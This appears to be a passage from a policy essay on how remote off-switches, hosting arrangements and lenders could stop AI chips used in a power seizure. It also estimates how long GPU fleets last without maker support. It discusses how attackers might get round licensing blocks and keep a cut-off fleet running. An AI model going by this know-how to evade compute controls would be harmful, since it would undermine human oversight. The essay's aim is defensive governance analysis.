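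The extra circuitry would take up little of the chip. One block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The work of checking the chips and running the licensing service is harder to estimate. Someone has to audit the layout to make sure no useful path through the chip avoids the blocks, then take apart a sample of finished chips to check that the factory followed the design. For a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day, the service would issue 2 billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Ordinary servers could handle that, but if the service were down for longer than the allowances lasted, all million chips would stop working.

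*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British government research funder ARIA, proposes a more ambitious design. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold one or more accelerators and a smaller computer called a guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out would pass through this processor, which could verify claims about the accelerators' computations and enforce rules about them. One possible rule would require an unexpired licence only for computations above a certain size. The guarantee processor might also need a firmware update about every three months, and would block the accelerators if the update did not arrive.

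If someone tried to open the enclosure, a system separate from the guarantee processor would erase the secrets inside and could also destroy the accelerator. Petrie and colleagues keep the two apart so that nobody can trigger the erasure or destruction remotely.

The advantage of these enclosures is that they could allow some uses and block others. An authority could stop large training runs, for example, without interrupting a hospital's software. But that rule would do little against a seizure of power, because a leader could keep running thousands of copies of a model the company had already trained. The rule would have to limit inference too, which would interrupt many more ordinary users. The technology is also further off. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect that early versions may have to compromise on security and on how complex the rules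 can be.

Security blocks look like the best of these designs if the only goal is to stop a cut-off fleet. They do less than a guarantee processor, so less can go wrong with them. Licensed firmware would be a reasonable stopgap for chips that ship before the blocks are ready.

Petrie mainly imagines the blocks being attacked by a private group with around $1 billion that works in secret to unlock at least 10,000 chips, and his harder case is an attack by a state. A frontier lab has much more money than the private group, and a leader who had already captured a government could also use the state's laboratories. But the blocks would only have to hold for longer than the attackers could wait. If the seizure had to succeed within months, a year's delay in unlocking a fleet would be enough.

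### The years before licensed chips replace old ones

Security blocks must be designed into a chip before a foundry makes it. Since designing a leading accelerator takes a year or longer, a decision at the end of 2026 to add them would probably produce the first chips that need a licence to run in 2028. Chips delivered before then would work without a licence, unless their operators had accepted new firmware.

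The older chips' share of the world's computing power would then shrink quickly. Epoch AI's recent growth figure is 2.6-fold a year. If that continued, and every new chip from every maker needed licences, unlicensed chips would make up 38% of the total after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three. Scrapping old chips would speed up the decline slightly. Any maker that left the blocks out would slow it. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, so they might see little reason to include the blocks unless a law required it.

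Those percentages are somewhat misleading, because the old chips would still be there. At the same growth rate, total sales would rise from 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 to about 135 million by the end of 2027, and all of them would run without anyone's permission. A company might keep many of them for years after licensed chips had become normal.

During the transition, a leader who was already considering a seizure and expected to depend on licensed chips by 2030 might also have a reason to act sooner. This does not seem a strong enough reason to reject off-switches, since installed chips cannot be switched off remotely now anyway, but it favours a short transition.

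### What the Chip Security Act would require

Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which deals with the security of exported chips. Congressional leaders want to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the measures on 3 December 2026 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the plan needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The Act had not become law by 5 December, but McGuire expected Congress to pass three export-control measures by the end of the year.

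The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the Act becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism, which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, has to help establish whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic inspections would be enough if the department chose them. But unless inspections are random or at very short notice, she notes, the owner can move chips before the inspectors arrive. The strictest option is for the chip to signal its location when it receives an electronic query, or ping.

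Nvidia's trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia apparently disagreed in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that the company's representatives had responded to the idea of tracking with "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises the interview, adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

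Foster wants the bill to pass, and his is the only account of those conversations. His account is still believable, because Fleet Intelligence already checks locations and Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for many customers less than three weeks later. But Foster was talking about tracking, so his account is not evidence that Nvidia can stop a chip or would agree to build one it could stop.

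The Act would not require an off-switch either. It would have the government study what further security mechanisms chips should carry. That study could consider licences, but it would not oblige anyone to build them. The Act's main requirement also applies only to chips that are exported or moved within or between foreign countries. It does not cover chips that stay in the United States, where the frontier labs have their largest sites. Passing the Act would therefore not make an American company's installed fleet any easier to stop.

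The law might help indirectly, because a chip that can prove its identity and location to an auditor needs some of the same secure components as a chip that checks licences. Petrie and colleagues outline how their enclosures could get much of their early development funding as a result of export controls and companies' wish to protect their models from theft.

### Who should hold the keys

An off-switch concentrates power, because whoever can refuse licences can shut down any AI company that uses the chips. A refusal could do more damage as more of the economy comes to run on AI. This objection is more serious than the worry about hackers because it applies even if the technology works perfectly.

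If Nvidia held the keys to a remote off-switch, the few executives who already decide which customers get new chips could also shut down installed ones. If the US government held them, the switch might work against a rebellious company, but not against a president who was part of a plot to seize power. That president could make the seizure easier by shutting down every AI company except a loyal one.

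The keys are also a single point of failure, which is consistent with Nvidia's argument. Anyone who stole them could sign unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, storing keys in specialised secure hardware and using different keys for different batches of chips. He also suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can sign. Anyone from the owner to a group of states could likewise control the rules for Petrie and colleagues' enclosures.

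Sharing the keys helps, but how much depends on how many signatures a licence needs. Suppose there are five key-holders. If a licence needs all five signatures, a thief has to steal five keys, but any one holder can shut down any company by refusing to sign. If it needs only one, no single holder can shut a company down, but a leader who is seizing power needs only one ally among the five to keep the fleet running. If it needs three, the leader needs three allies, and three refusals can stop the fleet. If a licence needs *k* signatures from *n* holders, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals block it.

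Raising the threshold therefore gives more protection against stolen keys but less against wrongful shutdowns. Petrie proposes shared keys mainly to guard against theft, and treats who should approve licences as outside the scope of his paper. A threshold of three out of five seems a sensible compromise, but it would be slow in a crisis. Three holders would have to conclude within days that a company's leader was seizing power, while that leader tried hard to look innocent. Most would probably keep signing until the evidence was overwhelming.

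It also matters where the holders are. A leader who was taking over the United States could threaten or replace American officials, judges and executives until enough of them signed. Holders in other countries would be harder to coerce, so at least three of the five would have to be abroad to prevent the leader from getting three signatures at home. But those three could then stop American data centres without any American's agreement, and it is hard to imagine Congress accepting that.

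## Who owns and holds the chips a lab uses

A company that runs a data centre can stop a customer from using the chips there by closing its account, disconnecting the network or cutting the power, even if the chips have no built-in off-switch. A supplier gives up that kind of control when it sells a chip, but somebody else usually has it, because the chips a lab uses often belong to another company and sit in that company's building.

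### Ownership and use

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added estimates of how much computing power the five leading developers use, regardless of who owns it.

| Developer | Use in December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
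|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | xAI itself, partly through leases |

The ranges are wide partly because Google and Meta do not publish how they divide their chips between their AI labs and other businesses such as advertising. The Anthropic figure rests mainly on a memo to OpenAI's investors, in which OpenAI put Anthropic's data centres at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI may have wanted its rival to look small. Even the SpaceXAI figure, the firmest of the five, is 635,000 in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

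The last column is much more certain. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, nearly half of the five developers' total, and cloud companies owned almost all of that capacity.

### Labs that own their chips, or whose parent companies do

Until SpaceX bought it in February 2026, xAI was the only major stand-alone AI developer that owned most of the computing power it used, according to Epoch AI. Once such a lab has paid for its chips, the maker has no right to them, and only a court or a government could lawfully take them. Physically stopping the chips requires getting into the site or cutting off its energy. The lab's technicians could do this in minutes if they turned against their leader. Police could perhaps do it within a day if they were willing and met no resistance.

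Even the local power company may have limited leverage. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to pay about $2 billion for mobile gas turbines to help power its data centres, according to its share sale prospectus, *S-1/A#2*.

Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and now SpaceXAI are part of larger companies that own the chips. A parent company can take chips away from its own lab without a court order. Google already divides its computing between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products, and Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind had 46% of Google's working chips at the end of 2025, with a range of 32% to 67%. Google's executives could reassign those chips with an internal instruction, and data-centre staff could probably carry it out within hours.

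This would stop the head of the lab, but it wouldn't stop the head of the parent company, who gives the instructions and can draw on every installed chip the company runs. It might even help that person. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation, and DeepMind used about 1.6 million of them. A chief executive who gave DeepMind the rest would more than double its computing power without buying any chips. Google's cloud customers and advertising systems would lose theirs, which would be ruinous for the business, but no supplier could prevent it.

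Boards can normally dismiss a chief executive, but this check is much weaker at SpaceX than at most companies. The company expected Elon Musk to hold 84.4% of the votes after its share sale in June 2026. Under its charter, only holders of a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as chief executive and chairman, and he held 93.6% of the Class B shares. Any chief executive with that much voting power could keep control of the data centres even if every other director objected.

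### Labs that rent from a host

In 2026 Anthropic added SpaceX and CoreWeave to its hosts. Hosts keep possession of the chips, so they have nothing to repossess. The lab has only a contract for access, typically for several years.

SpaceX had to describe its contract with Anthropic to investors, so the terms are unusually public. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Musk described it slightly differently, as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side after that, as quoted in Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*. The difference probably no longer matters, because SpaceX signed on 3 May, and if the 180 days ran from then, they ended on 30 October. On either account, SpaceX could now give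 notice and lawfully have its chips back in three months.

A host could stop serving a lab the same day and argue about the contract afterwards. Cloud companies' standard terms usually let them suspend customers who break the law, although labs negotiate their own contracts and keep most of them private. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before suspending its service. Parler went offline, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service.

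If one host cuts off a lab that uses several, the lab loses only the chips that host holds. Anthropic probably used a second Amazon site besides the Indiana campus at the end of 2025, which by Epoch AI's estimate would bring its Trainium chips to between 500,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Amazon alone could therefore have stopped 42% to 59% of Anthropic's computing, and somewhat more if it included the Nvidia chips Anthropic also rents from it. Amazon and Google together could have stopped most of the fleet.

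Hosts also have some control over the lab's finished models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and serving Claude to their customers used roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025. Epoch AI notes that a developer may not be able to move this capacity to research, because the host operates it.

### Leased and pledged chips

Few companies can pay cash for a large fleet of chips. Many lease their chips or borrow against them. A lender that takes chips as collateral has a claim on them if the borrower does not repay. Epoch AI's ownership estimates generally count leased and pledged chips as belonging to the technology company, even where outside investors own part of them.

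SpaceXAI leases part of its fleet. Bloomberg's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* (2025) described a special purpose vehicle, a company that investors create for a single deal, which would buy Nvidia processors and rent them to xAI for its Colossus 2 data centre. The lease was to run for five years, and the lenders had a claim on the GPUs but not on xAI's other assets, according to Verdict. By June 2026 SpaceX listed three equipment leases with Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder sits on SpaceX's board. The payments total about $20.2 billion over the life of the leases, and SpaceX or a subsidiary guarantees them.

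Nvidia still has a financial interest in some chips it has sold. It is an anchor investor in the Valor fund that bought $5.4 billion of hardware, including Nvidia's GB200 accelerators, and leased it to an xAI subsidiary, according to tED magazine's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction*. But Nvidia invested as a limited partner, which normally means having no say in the fund's decisions, and any right to take the hardware back belongs to the fund. The lease is "triple net", meaning that the tenant pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance. Although Valor owns the machines, SpaceX keeps them in its building and looks after them.

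CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) shows most clearly what lenders can do after a default. Under the agreement, banks and other lenders committed up to $3.1 billion to a CoreWeave subsidiary in May. The money pays for hardware dedicated to two customer contracts, according to CoreWeave (2026), which does not name the customers. CoreWeave (2025) did, however, announce an earlier loan of $2.6 billion for equipment to serve OpenAI. A lab may well be running its models on chips that its host has pledged to banks the lab has never dealt with.

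The lenders can act only after an event of default, which mainly means a missed payment, a broken promise, insolvency or the loss of an important contract. If the subsidiary is short of cash for a monthly payment, its owners have until 30 days after the due date to put in more money, and until then the lenders can't use the shortfall as grounds to seize anything. Many other broken promises can also be fixed within 30 days. After that, if enough lenders agree, they can demand the whole loan back at once. They can also have their collateral agent, a bank that holds their claim on the hardware, enforce it.

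None of the listed defaults depends on what a customer uses the chips for. As long as the customer pays its rent and CoreWeave keeps to its loan terms, the lenders have no right to intervene, even if they learn that the customer is staging a coup.

The loan may also make CoreWeave slower to act. If the customer contracts backing the loan are cancelled, CoreWeave is in default, and the agreement gives it no time to replace them. If CoreWeave only suspends the service, it has 90 days to sign a similar contract with a comparable customer. The lenders could waive a default, and they probably would if the customer was openly overthrowing the government. A host that only suspected this could not count on a waiver, and it would risk its own business by acting early.

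### Why a right to repossess may not stop a chip

The lenders' rights come partly from the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of laws that American states have adopted in much the same form. It allows a lender to take collateral after a default without going to court, but only if there is no "breach of the peace". If a guard refuses to open the gate, the lender will usually need a judge to order the borrower to hand over the hardware, and a sheriff or marshal to enforce the order. The Code gives the owner of leased equipment a similar right.

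Removing the chips would be slow even with access to the site. The first phase of Colossus 2 has about 110,000 GPUs. At 72 to a rack, they fill roughly 1,500 racks, each weighing more than a tonne. The Code also lets a lender disable equipment in place, which would be far quicker, but the lender would still have to get inside.

In an ordinary default, borrowers give in because they expect to face the same courts and banks next year. Someone seizing a state might expect to control the courts, or at least to ignore them for as long as necessary. If that person also controls the site, legal ownership of the chips adds very little to what the police could already do. A leader who stopped paying on the first day would also have at least a month, under terms like CoreWeave's, before the lenders could begin to act on the default.

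Lenders have an easier task when the chips are in a host's building, because the host is an ordinary company that will probably obey a court. However, they may not want to switch anything off. *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, advises that lenders in such deals need clear rights over the revenue account and the main contracts as well as the collateral. Lenders want those rights because the rent repays the loan. A lender that took over a fleet would have good reason to keep the tenant, unless the tenant was the problem.

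### How a host's leverage differs from a supplier's

Supplying Trainium chips only lets Amazon deny Anthropic new ones, but because Amazon also hosts the existing chips, it could cut off Anthropic's access to them, and the lab could lose about half its computing in a day. Nvidia can cut off a lab's access to installed chips only by persuading a host to do it.

If a chip maker acts alone, a cut-off leaves installed hardware running, because the maker's control ends at the sale. But OpenAI and Anthropic would lose the use of installed chips if their hosts joined in, which makes the deterrence argument stronger than its critics allow. The claim that installed hardware keeps running holds in full only where the leader who is seizing power also controls the data centres.

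SpaceX comes closest to that position. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 SpaceX's AI lab, then still xAI, rented only about 60,000 H100-equivalents from outside hosts, so those hosts could have shut off about a tenth of its fleet. Since then SpaceX has become a host, and Anthropic rents part of Colossus 2 as well as Colossus 1. According to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026), Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for computing power under a deal that began in October. A third tenant, the start-up Reflection AI, pays $150 million a month.

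A company that rents out chips still has them after it ends the rental. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. Anthropic was renting at least the 280,000 at Colossus 1, and Google's deal covers about another 280,000. That would leave at most 840,000 for SpaceX's own lab. If SpaceX took back the rented chips, its lab would have two thirds more computing power, and two of its main competitors would have less.

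Losing its three tenants would cost SpaceX about $2.3 billion a month at full rates, or $28 billion a year, compared with total company revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, newly signed cloud deals already brought in $1.6 billion of its AI division's $2.56 billion in revenue (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A company that cares about profit would keep its tenants, but a leader who expected to control a government within months might consider the loss worthwhile.

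Other hosts have the same commercial reasons to keep a lab connected, which weakens their threat to cut it off. A host that evicted a frontier lab would lose one of the industry's largest customers, perhaps on evidence that later proves wrong. The lab's hosts also compete with each other, and each would prefer that another evict the lab first. But a host can wait for better evidence than a supplier can, because its cut-off takes effect immediately.

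The labs' dependence on hosts may not last. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in investing in their own computing, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026. Google will have only a supplier's leverage over those TPUs if Anthropic puts them in buildings Anthropic controls. If they go in someone else's building, the site's operator will still be able to turn them off, even though Anthropic owns them.

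## How long chips keep working without the maker's support

If a leader controls both the chips and the building, no outside host can cut off access to them. Suppliers could still withdraw support, and the chips would then have to run on the software, spare parts and expertise the company already had. This matters most for Nvidia GPUs in a data centre that the leader's own company runs, since Google and Amazon mostly host their own chips.

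Withdrawing support would stop very few of those GPUs straight away. The rest would fail gradually, and estimates of how fast vary enormously. Some of the disagreement comes from confusing a chip's physical life, which is how long it keeps working, with how long it is worth running.

### What the maker provides

A GPU needs firmware and a driver, the software that lets a server's operating system use the chip. Makers update both to fix bugs and support new programs. If the updates stop, the installed versions keep working. Nvidia warns in its software licence agreement, last changed in May 2026, that customers who skip updates may have problems with operability and compatibility, but the agreement does not say that anything will shut down.

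Some owners of older chips already work without new software support. Nvidia dropped its Volta generation from CUDA, its software for programming GPUs, in August 2025, eight years after Volta's launch (Zeoli, 2026, *How Long Does a GPU Last?*). Volta chips still run programs written for earlier versions of CUDA. A cut-off fleet would be in much the same position, and it would not need drivers for new chips because it would not get any.

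Some bugs, however, can't be fixed without the maker. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that faulty firmware made some storage drives stop accepting new data during a training job on about 32,000 GPUs at Meta. Without the drive maker's help, an operator would have to work around such a fault or do without the drives. Missing security fixes are a more gradual problem. They don't affect a chip's speed, but they leave known flaws open, and a company in the middle of seizing a state would have capable enemies looking for those flaws.

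In theory, software licences give Nvidia more control. Nvidia generally sells software subscriptions per GPU, and they include support, upgrades and maintenance. When a subscription ends, the customer must stop using the software. A customer with a perpetual licence may keep using the last supported version. Nvidia can also end the agreement early if a customer breaks the law, and the customer must then destroy every copy of the software. But a leader who is overthrowing a government would probably ignore a contractual duty to delete it.

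Nvidia uses technical means to enforce one kind of licence, for software that shares a GPU among virtual machines (simulated computers running on one physical server). According to Nvidia's *Licensing*, a virtual machine that starts without a licence has 20 minutes before its computing speed drops to an idle level. One that loses contact with the licence server has seven days by default. Nvidia manages one version of that server itself, so it could refuse to renew licences there.

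This is the closest thing in use today to Petrie's licence-based off-switch, but the check is in optional software, not in the chip. Rafay, which sells GPU management software, explains that on a server without virtual machines, the driver runs ordinary CUDA programs with no enterprise licence. Big training runs normally use whole GPUs, so a frontier lab would probably lose little without the licence.

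A company running its own models on its own machines would lose even less from the end of remote attestation, in which a chip proves to someone elsewhere that it is genuine and running approved software. Such a company usually has no one to convince. Cloud customers want this proof when they rent machines that are meant to keep their data secret even from the host, and some of them might leave if Nvidia stopped vouching for their provider's chips.

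Warranties and field engineers matter more as time passes. Without a warranty, each failed chip is a permanent loss unless the company has a spare. Nvidia's warranty costs have risen, but the increase does not reveal a failure rate. It could reflect more frequent failures, as BGR's *Nvidia's Newest GPUs Are Costing 1,000% More In Warranty Claims* suggests, but the article also mentions more expensive parts and labour, and Nvidia has sold far more chips.

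Engineers from the maker help with faults that the operator's own staff can't diagnose. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure*, examined 72,550 repair tickets from four years on one large AI platform. They sorted faults by whether they involved hardware, firmware, management software or the system that schedules jobs and repairs. Tickets involving only one of these took 5.5 days on average to resolve. The 528 tickets involving all four, under 1% of the total, took 36.5 days. Without the maker's engineers, these faults would take the longest to fix, and the staff might give up on some of the machines.

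### The claim that GPUs last three years at most

If chips wore out within three years, ending warranty replacements would be a serious threat. The claim that they do goes back to 2024, when Shilov reported in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* that an unnamed architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected heavily used GPUs to last one or two years, and three at most. Shilov could not verify who the architect was, but Sayers repeated the claim in August 2026 in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*.

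In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced the quotation to an anonymous investor's social media post. The quotation seems to come from a service that pays industry insiders by the hour to answer questions. Goedecke suspects the architect was estimating casually, since someone who knew Google's actual failure rate would probably have given it.

Many older chips are still in use. Google has said it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation. Amazon's cloud chief said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100s, the Nvidia GPUs that came out in 2020. In August CoreWeave signed contracts to rent out A100s into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Google's cloud service offered the P100 until this September, nine years after its launch by Zeoli's count, and Microsoft's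 offered the V100 for eight years. Zeoli says chip failure was not the reason for either withdrawal.

These examples rule out a three-year limit, but they don't give a failure rate. A cloud company can keep renting out A100s while replacing many of them, and a server that has never been retired may contain several replacement GPUs. Google also designs its own TPUs, so its old ones have always had their maker's support.

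Supercomputers provide better evidence because their operators track individual chips. Goedecke cites a survival study of Titan, an Oak Ridge National Laboratory supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Its GPUs sat in stacked cages with cold air rising from below. In the bottom cage, more than 95% survived three years. After six years, over 90% of those nearest the cold air were still working, compared with a little over 60% of those at the top of the same cage. These six-year figures are equivalent to constant annual losses of about 1.7% for the cooler group and 8% for the hotter group.

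Titan's successor, Summit, had 27,756 V100s. Zeoli reports that they ran at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years and that only 0.4% ever had a double-bit memory error, which the chip cannot correct. That is a low rate, but it covers only one kind of GPU failure. Today's accelerators also draw much more power than either machine's chips did, and the extra heat can shorten their life.

### Interruptions and dead chips

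The usually cited failure rate for newer chips, 9% a year, comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model in 2024. Over 54 days on 16,384 H100s, the job had 419 unplanned interruptions. Meta attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory, a total of 220, or 1.34 per 100 chips. At that rate, there would be about 9.1 interruptions per 100 chips in a year. Shilov treats this as a failure rate and multiplies it by three to get 27% after three years. Even if every interruption permanently disabled a chip, the figure should be about 25%, because a disabled chip can't fail again.

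But an interruption usually doesn't permanently disable a chip. Thousands of GPUs work in step on a large training job, so if one crashes, the whole job stops and restarts from its last saved state. The crashed GPU may be working again within minutes. H100s, for example, have spare rows of memory and can replace a bad row with a spare at the next reset. Meta would have counted such a fault as an interruption even though the chip was still usable.

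Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 GPUs over 855 days in Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with records of both errors and replacements. A node, which is one server with its GPUs, ran for 67 hours on average between errors and took 0.3 hours to return to service. It was therefore available 99.5% of the time, with about seven minutes of downtime a day. This slightly understates availability, because the calculation assumes that every error took the node down.

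The study's best-known finding is that large systems need 5% to 20% spare capacity. It comes from a simulated month-long training job on 800 GPUs, with a 1% chance of a GPU failure each hour. The job needed 160 extra GPUs to keep going when recovery took 40 minutes, but only 40 when recovery took 5 minutes. These spares replace machines that are briefly out of action, so the 5% to 20% range doesn't measure how many chips fail permanently.

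Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) revised the study three months later, leaving out the weaker A40 GPUs and adding newer data. Availability was 99.4% for A100 nodes and 99.3% for H100 nodes, and the spare capacity needed fell to 5%. They also reported that staff replaced four of the 448 A100s in 895 days and two of the 608 H100s in 146 days. Zeoli converts these into yearly rates of 0.36% and 0.82%.

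In the H100 records, uncorrectable memory errors were 12 times as common as chip replacements. The 608 chips had 24 of these errors in 146 days, or nearly 10 per 100 chips a year, which is close to the Llama 3 figure. Only two chips needed replacing.

Delta's rates are probably too low for a frontier lab. Six replacements is a tiny sample, and the H100s had been in service for only five months. Average utilisation was 51% for the A100s and 41% for the H100s, and a lab would work its chips harder. The staff had also removed many bad GPUs during testing, before the revised study's count began. H100s may also age worse than A100s. They have 2.4 times as much memory but the same limit of 512 replacement rows, and H100s failed to replace a bad row eight times, whereas no A100 failed to do so over a much longer period.

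Evidence from 2026 confirms that counting interruptions overstates how many chips are lost, but estimates of how much vary. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting fixed 73%. Some of the remaining failures would have needed only a reset or a new cable. Operators also remove machines that are slow or only suspected of being faulty (*From Detection to Recovery*, 2026), so counting removed machines also overstates how many are broken.

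Meta's newer data show the same pattern. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 interruptions in the job on 32,000 GPUs. GPU memory caused 155 and faulty GPU computation caused 50. Another 37 involved corrupted numbers. The engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, so counting each interruption as a lost machine would overstate the losses.

Salpekar and colleagues also estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes, or about 29,000 a year. If GPUs and their memory cause just under a third of these, as they did in the smaller job, they cause about 9 failures per 100 chips a year, the same rate as for Llama 3. The smaller job had a lower rate, with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. If each server held eight GPUs, about 3 interruptions per 100 chips a year came from GPUs and memory. It isn't clear why the two rates differ so much, but both count interruptions, so permanent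 losses should be lower still.

The best evidence for a faster decline comes from IBM. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites the company's report that hardware in its AI clusters failed at a rate of 2% to 5% a month. Many of those failures needed repair by the vendor, which a cut-off fleet would not get. The failed part may often have been something other than a GPU, such as a power supply or a circuit board, but a server whose power supply has failed cannot run until someone finds a replacement.

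### How many of 100,000 chips would survive

Suppose a fleet starts with 100,000 working chips, loses a fraction *r* of those remaining each year and gets no replacements. After *t* years the number left is

100,000 × (1 − *r*)^*t*

At 9% a year, three years leave 100,000 × 0.91³, or about 75,000 chips. The table adds other rates, including IBM's.

| Loss rate | Where it comes from | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
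|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% a year | H100 replacements on Delta | 99,600 | 99,200 | 97,600 | 96,100 |
| 3% a year | Delta's rate, raised for harder use | 98,500 | 97,000 | 91,300 | 85,900 |
| 9% a year | Llama 3, if every GPU or memory interruption killed a chip | 95,400 | 91,000 | 75,400 | 62,400 |
| 2% a month | IBM's lower figure, with no repairs | 88,600 | 78,500 | 48,300 | 29,800 |
| 5% a month | IBM's higher figure, with no repairs | 73,500 | 54,000 | 15,800 | 4,600 |

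About 3% a year seems the most reasonable guess for a well-run fleet. That is almost four times the rate at which Delta's staff replaced H100s, which leaves room for heavier use and for faults the maker would otherwise have helped fix. The 9% row is a cautious upper estimate for the chips themselves.

IBM's rows are too pessimistic because they leave out repairs by the operator's own technicians and usable chips in broken servers. If the technicians could fix half of the failures without the vendor, between 40% and 70% of the chips would remain after three years. That would still be a severe loss, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on Delta's six replacements. The difference between the IBM and Delta figures matters much less over six months, since even losing 5% a month would leave nearly three quarters of the fleet.

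The formula also assumes a constant loss rate. Electronic equipment tends to fail most when new and when old, so a fleet already past its first few months might do better than the table at first and worse later. By five years, ageing could make the 3% row too optimistic.

### Spares, salvaged parts and lighter use

Most large operators already keep spare machines because training jobs need them. A company with 5% more chips than it needed could cover all its losses for about six months if it lost 9% of its chips a year, or for about 19 months if it lost 3%. With 20% extra, the spares would last nearly two years at the 9% rate and six years at the 3% rate.

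Salvage may matter even more. Many AI servers hold eight GPUs. At a 3% annual failure rate, an individual chip has a 91% chance of surviving three years, but the chance that all eight in a server survive is only 48%. If the operator scrapped every server that lost a chip, more than half the fleet would be gone in three years, even though most of the scrapped chips would still work. Technicians can avoid this by combining working parts from several broken servers, much as airlines cut off from new parts have taken them from grounded aircraft. But they can't replace an accelerator's memory alone, because it shares a package with the processor.

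Chips would also last longer if the company ran them more gently. The architect Shilov quotes recommended lower utilisation for this reason, and the gap between Titan's hot and cool GPUs suggests that better cooling helps a great deal. A company that had lost its customers in a crisis might have idle capacity anyway. But a leader in a hurry would want as much work as possible from every chip, and would probably accept the extra wear if the chips might be needed for less than a year.

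### Networks, cooling and whole racks

A large training job can't make much use of a working chip that the network can't reach. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives failure rates from Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company. Each month, 0.057% of the links between servers and the switches on top of their racks fail, and 0.051% of those switches crash or have a critical error. If nobody repaired anything, about 4% of servers would lose their link or their switch within three years. If 3% of chips also failed each year, about 88,000 of the 100,000 chips would still be working and connected after three years. A crashed switch often needs only a restart, and Alibaba connects each server to two switches so that one failure doesn't isolate it.

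The larger problem is lost time. At more than 100,000 accelerators, *MCCL* (2026) describes failures of network parts as a near certainty, and one of them can halt an entire job. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that a cluster of that size spends 44% of its time training if it has a failure every 18 minutes and takes 10 minutes to recover from each. They raised this to 80% with software that lets the rest of the cluster continue while one group of GPUs restarts. The job on 32,000 GPUs spent 95% to 97% of its time training without this software. A cut-off company with good engineers could probably still train large models, though it might have to use smaller groups of chips.

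Running finished models is less fragile than training new ones. One copy of a model needs far fewer chips than a training run, so a broken link interrupts a few copies while the others keep working. A leader who mainly wanted many copies of an existing model would therefore notice failures less than one who still had to train a better model.

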